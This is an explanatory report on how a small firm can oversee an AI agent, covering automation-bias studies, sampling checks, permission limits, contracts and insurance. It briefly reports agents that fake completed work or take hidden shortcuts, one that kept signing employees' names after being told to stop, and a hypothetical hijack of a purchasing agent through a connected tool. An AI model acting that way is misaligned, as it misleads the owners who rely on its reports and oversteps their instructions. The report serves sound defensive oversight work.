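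The interviews are evidence of what experienced people say they do. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count how many errors the developers missed, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers infer, reasonably, that less expert users would struggle more. A café owner might take a similar shortcut by assuming that the rota is fair because nobody has complained.

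*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there gave agents ordinary research tasks and examined the results and logs. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task, but a closer look showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, which someone reading only the final answer would have missed.

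Passi and Singh draw on this work and earlier research to argue that a reviewer needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. The ability to pause an agent is little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to pause it. The laboratory team examined finished runs rather than watching agents continuously, so its experience is better evidence about auditing afterwards than about live monitoring. The recommendation that builders and deployers share responsibility for oversight is an argument about what is fair and practical rather than a finding.

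Samir Passi is an author of all three of these 2026 works, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among three separate research groups.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

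In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber. Vasquez bore some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job that consisted largely of watching a machine drive.

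Lee and colleagues interviewed five bankers and loan officers whose software approved or refused loans. The bankers had to explain the software's decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for decisions they no longer make.

Supervisors can end up in the same position. For *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, researchers interviewed 26 junior and middle managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses between 2018 and 2025. Remote corporate systems set targets that the managers had to enforce while working under the same systems. Some softened or reinterpreted the systems' demands and hid this from their superiors. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, which may have attracted frustrated managers, though they also sought out managers who did not fit that pattern. The interviews are good evidence of how these managers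 saw their work, but the broader claim that algorithms have moved power from supervisors to headquarters is partly the researchers' interpretation.

If managers have to hide it when they don't follow the software, the company's records will overstate how often they agreed with it. Someone who later used those records to judge whether review worked would conclude that the software was rarely wrong.

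A shift leader is a typical victim of unfair blame for an AI agent's mistakes if the owner tells her to approve the agent's rota each evening but gives her no time to read it and no power to change it. An owner who buys the agent and keeps the savings is a much less typical victim, but may have a similar complaint against the vendor when the fault lies in a model that only the vendor can inspect.

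### Rules set before the agent acts

Much of this criticism concerns review during or after the agent's work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people should do more of the oversight beforehand. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. She gains little by delegating if she has to approve each message, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she won't notice that the agent has been curt with students or careless with unpublished results.

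Under one proposal, an owner who delegates management to an AI agent first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out rules, limits, values and when the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within these terms, and the owner then inspects what happened and revises the agenda. A human assistant would pick up much of the agenda's content from training and conversation, but an agent needs it in writing. A café owner might write that sick leave must never affect who gets shifts, and that the agent must ask before cutting anyone's hours.

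Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, go further in delegating daily work to a manager agent, which assigns and monitors tasks while a person sets the goals and supervises from a distance. In their own tests, GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, struggled to finish the work, respect the constraints and keep to time all at once.

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and no experiment. Two of the failures they discuss, poor specification and poor compliance, have already occurred in real deployments. A specification can be poor because the owner didn't foresee a situation that matters. At the Stockholm café, nobody seems to have foreseen that Mona would sign emails with employees' names. Mona also failed to comply with a rule when it signed a second employee's name after Andon Labs had told it to stop. Baum and colleagues propose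 that the owner find such failures during inspection, but inspection is a form of human review, so automation bias can affect it too. Their approach usefully reduces the number of decisions that need a person's attention, but someone still has to notice when a rule has failed.

They also argue that the person who sets the agenda is morally answerable for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This standard is demanding for an owner, but it avoids making a moral crumple zone of a shift leader who only inherited an "approve" button and never had the chance to take precautions.

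### Conditions under which review improves

A reviewer who reaches a judgment before seeing the software's advice can compare the two. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 participants who were asked to replace ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide first and could then change their answer, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, which gives vendors a reason to leave them out.

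Reviewers who decide before seeing an AI's advice may reject correct advice as well as mistakes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore helps most when the reviewer is good at the task. An owner who knows an employee's work should probably decide before reading the agent's recommendation. Deciding first would help less if the owner had never hired a bookkeeper and was comparing two applicants for that job.

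The case for reviewing fewer decisions rests partly on research into attention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one per visit. Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This supports Passi and Singh's warning that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than a poor one. The reliable agent may still do less damage overall, since it makes fewer errors.

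Access to source records helps if checking them is easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze alone. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. If so, a link from the agent's claim of 17 late arrivals to the time-clock entries should help reviewers more than a long account of the agent's reasoning. The students in the 1999 flight experiment had accurate gauges in view and still followed the aid, so having the records available is not enough.

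There is less experimental evidence on reviewers' authority to overrule decisions. Reviewers need it to correct mistakes, but Wilson's participants could choose any candidate and still followed the software. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. The authority to overrule probably works best when reviewers also have to give someone reasons for their decisions.

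### An owner who reviews alone

None of these experiments put a small-business owner in charge of an AI agent. How well the results apply to that situation depends on the decision.

Of the tasks a small organization might delegate, hiring strangers is the closest to these experiments. An owner with one evening to review sixty résumés is in much the same position as Wilson's participants, who had about a minute for each qualified candidate. The owner has more at stake and can take longer, but still won't see a racial pattern when filling a single vacancy.

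Dismissal decisions resemble the experiments less closely. The owner of a twelve-person café has worked beside the Saturday opener, knows whether she is usually late and can ask her why. That knowledge doesn't come from the agent, so automation bias is probably weaker. The owner's personal likes and dislikes may be stronger, though, and the Commission's experiment shows that these can persist even when reviewers are skeptical of software.

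Timesheets and rotas are probably the worst case for human review, because they are numerous, dull and mostly correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 such decisions, five of them wrong, and the owner spends three minutes checking each. An owner who catches errors at the same rate as the very experienced radiologists will find about two of the five after five hours of work. Nobody has measured the rate for rotas, but most owners would stop checking well before the hundredth decision.

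Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and separating the person who reviews the agent's output from the person who benefits when it is approved. Large organizations can do both, but in the café the only reviewer is also the person who benefits. Adding a second reviewer might help less than expected, though. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs of students were no better than individuals at catching an automated aid's mistakes.

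The owner mainly lacks a reason to look for errors that don't hurt the business. An owner who pays for 6,000 unwanted napkins will read the next order carefully. But if the agent trims ten minutes from the recorded length of each closing shift, the business saves money and the staff lose pay. The staff are more likely than the owner to notice, provided they can see the recorded hours.

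## Controls an owner can afford, worked out for a twelve-person firm

Staff can check their own hours, but most of an AI agent's daily work concerns customers, suppliers and stock. In a small firm, only the owner is likely to check that work, and the owner has little time.

### Forty-five minutes for 200 actions

This section uses the example of an invented firm whose twelve employees repair boilers and washing machines in customers' homes. Its AI agent takes 200 actions a day, counting only those that change a record, spend money or contact a person. The owner has 45 minutes a day to review them. All the firm's figures are illustrative.

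Checking every action for two minutes would take 400 minutes, or six hours and forty minutes. The owner could instead divide the time like this:

| What the owner checks | Actions | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| A random 5% of the other 194 | about 10 | 1.5 | 15 |

Suppose 2% of the routine actions are wrong, or about four a day. Ten daily checks will include at least one error on 18% of days (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a week's 50 checks will include one in 64% of weeks. Experiments have shown that reviewers also overlook errors in the work they check. If the owner notices only half of them, the checks will catch an error in about 40% of weeks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

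The sample is therefore a poor way to catch individual errors. The 50 checks will include about one of the roughly 19 wrong actions in a week. Finding it helps mainly if the owner asks what caused it. If the agent booked a visit too soon after the previous one because it ignores travel time, correcting its scheduling rule fixes many other bookings too.

A week with no errors found is also weak evidence. Even if 6% of actions were wrong, the week's 50 checks would include no errors about one week in 22. After four such weeks, or 200 checks, an error rate above 1.5% is unlikely, provided the owner would have noticed any errors.

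These calculations assume that each checked action has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An agent's errors probably come in bursts, because one misread price list can make thirty quotes wrong in an afternoon. Suppose 8% of actions are wrong in one week out of four and none are wrong in the other three, which still averages 2%. The checks would then include an error in only about a quarter of all weeks, but they would include at least one in 98% of the bad weeks. A sample that isn't random is more dangerous than bursts of errors, because an owner who always opens the first ten messages of the morning will never see what the agent does at night.

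Sampling often misses rare errors. If the agent makes a particular mistake once a week, the sample has about a 5% chance of including it, so the owner might wait four or five months to see one. Serious actions therefore need a separate control.

A cautious owner would start by having the agent take 20 actions a day, because checking all of them takes 40 minutes. After ten working days, the owner would have the 200 checks needed for a reasonable first estimate of the error rate.

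### Sorting actions by what they do to people

The owner has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The paper recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. It also recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

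IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, describes how the automation company Dayos did this for its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled requests such as password resets alone, with biweekly audits, and these made up 60% of the total. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10%. The repair firm can use the same method, but it would need to send a smaller share of its agent's actions for approval. At 30%, the owner would have 60 approvals a day, which would take five hours at five minutes each.

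Whether an action can be reversed also depends on whom it affects. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not undo the change. It also depends on how soon the owner acts. If the repair firm's agent moves a Tuesday visit to Thursday, the owner can easily restore the original time on Monday, but by Wednesday it has passed.

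| Class of action | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Serious for a person and hard to undo | Warnings, dismissals, rejecting applicants, editing recorded hours | Ban |
| Potentially serious, but someone can still check it in time | Cutting shifts, refusing a refund, canceling a same-day visit, quotes above $1,000 | Approval gate |
| Costs money but has little effect on people | Ordering parts | Spending limit, plus the sample |
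| Easy to correct | Appointment times, payment reminders | Random sample |
| Changes nothing | Looking up stock | Log alone |

The bans are stricter than most laws, which often let an agent recommend a dismissal if a person checks it. The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter still and advises organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a hijacked agent could do far more damage than in a repair firm. But taken literally, its advice would also rule out letting an agent cut shifts, even with an approval gate. An owner who wants to follow it closely could limit the agent to collecting facts for such decisions.

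### Limits outside the agent's instructions

A written instruction does not reliably stop an agent, as Mona's emails to the Stockholm licensing officials showed. IMDA recommends limits that the surrounding system enforces, since an agent cannot use a tool it has no access to. In a small firm, this mostly means controlling which accounts and passwords the agent has.

To enforce the bans, the owner gives the agent no login for personnel files and lets it read recorded hours but not change them. For the approval gate, the agent's account can save a draft, but only the owner's account can send it. These controls work only if the software offers separate permissions, so the owner should check before buying.

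The firm's bank can enforce the spending limit with a card that allows at most $100 per purchase and $1,000 a day. The firm needs both limits. With only the per-purchase limit, the agent could spend $2,400 a day on 24 orders, and a run of small duplicate orders, like Mona's, might never trigger it. With both, the agent can spend at most $2,000 on the card over a weekend. But the card limits don't stop the agent from charging customers too little, the gap that The Wall Street Journal's reporters exploited, so the invoicing program needs a minimum price that the agent can't change.

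Outsiders can also exploit an agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, listed similarly broad access, including a bank account, purchasing, hiring and scheduling. In a repair firm, the attack might be just an email claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed. If only the owner can add payees at the bank, the agent cannot send money to the new account.

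A firm that wants an agent to run payroll could borrow an idea from Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework. Terminal 3's human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run, and the agent has no access to salaries or account numbers. Terminal 3 enforces this with special hardware, but a small firm could set a ceiling at its bank. The ceiling would stop a large overpayment but not an underpayment, the error that hurts staff.

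The approval gate can become a formality. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. An owner who spends ten seconds on each of 30 weekly approvals is not reviewing them. A low refusal rate alone is weaker evidence that approval has become a formality.

### Facts from the bank, the till and the staff

HurumoAI's founder learned that agents can report work that never happened, so an owner needs sources that the agent does not write. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends independent monitoring to cross-check agents' reports, and denying agents write access to logs. A small firm already has several independent records:

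| What the agent reports | Where the owner can check |
|---|---|
| Customers paid $8,100 this week | Bank statement and card terminal totals |
| All 38 visits took place | Technicians' own job sheets |
| The parts have arrived | Delivery notes and a quick count of one shelf |
| Everyone's hours are correct | A statement that the payroll service sends directly to each employee |
| Nobody complained | Calls to a number the agent does not answer, and public reviews |

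The bookkeeper could compare the money and the visits in about 20 minutes a week. If twelve employees each spend two paid minutes on their hours statement, that adds 24 minutes. Employees need to be able to report errors to a person without worrying that the agent will label them as difficult employees.

The last row is the least reliable because customers the agent wrongly turns away rarely complain. Each week, the owner could phone two customers the agent turned away and ask what happened.

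### A delegation record on one page

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications. They found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who should review, what evidence the reviewer should use and what authority the reviewer has to overrule. A twelve-person firm can answer these questions in a one-page document.

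The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), Australian advice for organizations new to AI, covers much of what belongs there. It recommends naming a person accountable for each system, keeping a register of AI systems, giving people a way to challenge decisions, and making sure someone can pause or shut a system down. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* offers templates for the register and an AI policy. The repair firm's record might contain:

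| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The owner answers for what the agent does and alone changes its instructions, limits and logins |
| What may the agent do? | Answer customers, book visits, send payment reminders, and order parts up to $100 each and $1,000 a day |
| What needs approval? | Cutting shifts, refusing refunds, canceling same-day visits, quotes above $1,000 |
| What may it never do? | Warn, dismiss or reject anyone, edit recorded hours, or count sick leave when assigning work |
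| How do workers reach a person? | They call the owner, or the bookkeeper if the owner is the problem, and get an answer within two working days |
| How do customers reach a person? | Every message gives the office number, and a person answers it during opening hours |
| How does someone stop the agent? | Freeze its card, disable its logins and forward its phone line to the office |
| Who covers for the owner? | The office coordinator, who can approve or refuse; if neither is available, gated actions wait |
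| How does work continue without it? | The booking system emails the next day's visits to the coordinator every evening |
| When does the owner revise this? | After a serious error, when the vendor changes the model, and every six months |

Every step for stopping the agent works without its cooperation. At least two people should know the steps and try them on a quiet afternoon.

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the approver can't be reached. That is sensible for a large quote but not when a customer reports smelling gas. For emergencies, the firm needs a fixed message that gives the customer the gas company's emergency number, as well as an automatic call to the technician on duty. The coordinator also needs half an hour a day for approvals while the owner is away.

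After the vendor changes the model, the owner could double the sample for a week. At a 2% error rate, 100 checks would include at least one error 87% of the time.

A dated record can help show that the firm took reasonable care, but it should describe only what the firm actually does. If it lists a daily review that the owner stopped doing in March, a claimant's lawyer will point that out, and the record can count against the firm.

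### What the vendor's contract covers

When the agent's mistake leads to a claim, the contract decides how much of the cost the firm can pass to the vendor.

| Term | What it does | What a small firm should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | One side promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other | Who protects whom, and whether employment claims count |
| Liability cap | Sets the most the vendor will pay | The amount, and whether the indemnity falls under it |
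| Data access | Lets the customer obtain logs and records | Export in a readable form, including after cancellation |
| Audit | Lets the customer inspect or test the system | The vendor's own test results, if inspection is unrealistic |

The liability cap is often the contract term that matters most. Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the repair firm pays $330 a month, the vendor would owe at most $3,960, including under any indemnity subject to the cap. On a $40,000 claim, the firm would bear the remaining $36,040 even if the vendor admitted that its software was at fault.

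IMDA advises organizations to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. Where gaps remain, it suggests reconsidering the deployment or limiting it, for example by keeping sensitive data away from the agent. Limiting the deployment is useful for an owner who cannot negotiate the terms. If the terms don't cover employment claims, the firm can keep personnel decisions out of the agent's work.

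Before buying, an owner can also ask the supplier for proof that it has properly tested the system, as the National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends. For hiring software, the firm should ask for test results by age, sex and race. It should also ask for a contractual right to keep a copy, because the court in *Mobley v. Workday* let the vendor withhold its bias tests as privileged.

The Australian Signals Directorate tells small businesses to check a platform's settings, terms and privacy policy to see how it uses their data. It cites a contractor for an Australian organization who uploaded names, contact details and health records to an AI system in early 2025, causing a serious data spill. NCSC New Zealand helped produce a small-business guide that includes a checklist for owners.

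### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Until recently, an ordinary business insurance policy might have covered harm caused by AI because it did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick compares this with cyber risk, which insurers also covered under policies that did not mention it, before they wrote exclusions and sold separate policies.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, introduced three standard exclusions that American insurers can add to liability policies. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from an association of insurance agents, lists them:

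| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, so the definition includes any agent built on a language model. If the repair firm's agent tells a customer to reopen a valve and the kitchen floods, CG 40 47 would probably exclude the damage. Coverage is less clear if the agent only booked the visit and the technician made a mistake. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), no leading case yet indicates how courts will interpret the AI exclusions.

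The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so a supplier's AI might trigger it. It also excludes claims over the insured firm's own AI policies and procedures, which could include the delegation record.

Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July 2026, Insurance Journal quoted a lawyer who had seen more insurers file to use the ISO forms but did not know what each insurer would do. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the forms immediately, though Testudo benefits if firms believe this. Joe Lam of Verisk,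 who helped write the forms, argues that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

A separate employment practices policy usually covers claims by employees, such as those for discrimination or wrongful dismissal. The ISO forms do not apply to that policy, though an insurer could add its own exclusion. These policies commonly exclude claims for unpaid wages or pay only some of the legal costs. If an agent cuts hours from timesheets, the owner may have no insurance for a claim that can make them personally liable.

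Some insurers now sell AI cover, including Armilla, Munich Re and Testudo, according to Big "I". Testudo's policy is for companies that use other vendors' generative AI. It covers customers' financial losses from AI errors, as well as injury, property damage, defamation and data leaks, but its listed risks do not include employees' claims over discrimination or dismissal. The policy is claims-made, so it generally pays only for claims that arrive while it is in force, and a firm that cancels may have no cover for earlier mistakes.

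When the firm renews its insurance, the owner should ask the broker in writing whether any policy contains an AI exclusion, and should describe exactly what the agent does. A vague or false answer on the application can give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim.

### When the controls cost more than they save

Suppose the agent saves the office coordinator six hours a day. The coordinator also made mistakes, so only the agent's extra mistakes count against it.

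| Item | Dollars per working day |
|---|---|
| Coordinator's time saved, 6 hours at $25 | +150 |
| Owner's review, 45 minutes at $80 an hour | −60 |
| Subscription | −15 |
| Weekly checks by the bookkeeper and staff | −4 |
| Two extra mistakes at $20 each | −40 |
| Gain | 31 |

The gain would disappear if review took another 24 minutes a day, or if each mistake cost $36 instead of $20. Checking all 200 actions would cost $533 in the owner's time and save $150. If the owner spends two eight-hour days setting up the logins, limits and record, the firm needs about two months to recover that cost.

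The approval gate is the most expensive control, at $40 a day for six actions. If the coordinator could decide all six without the agent in ten minutes each, that would cost $25 a day. The firm would do better to keep the agent out of those decisions, unless the decisions need the owner's judgment anyway.

The same comparison supports the ban on delegating warnings to the agent. A firm of twelve might issue three a year. If the owner needs an hour to prepare one alone and 45 minutes to check the agent's version, delegation saves 45 minutes a year and adds a legal risk. An appointment message takes three minutes to write by hand, and checking a sample takes about five seconds per message on average. Delegation saves the most time on frequent actions that a person can check quickly and correct easily.

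The $20 covers only what a mistake costs the firm. A customer who takes an unpaid afternoon off to wait for a technician who never arrives might lose $80. If that happens once a day, customers lose more than the firm gains, even though the owner's accounts still show a profit.

Ordinary software may do some of the work more cheaply. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to consider alternatives to AI agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. If a simple booking page took over 94 of the 194 routine actions, the owner's ten daily checks would cover a tenth of the remaining 100, and a 2% error rate would mean two wrong actions a day instead of about four.
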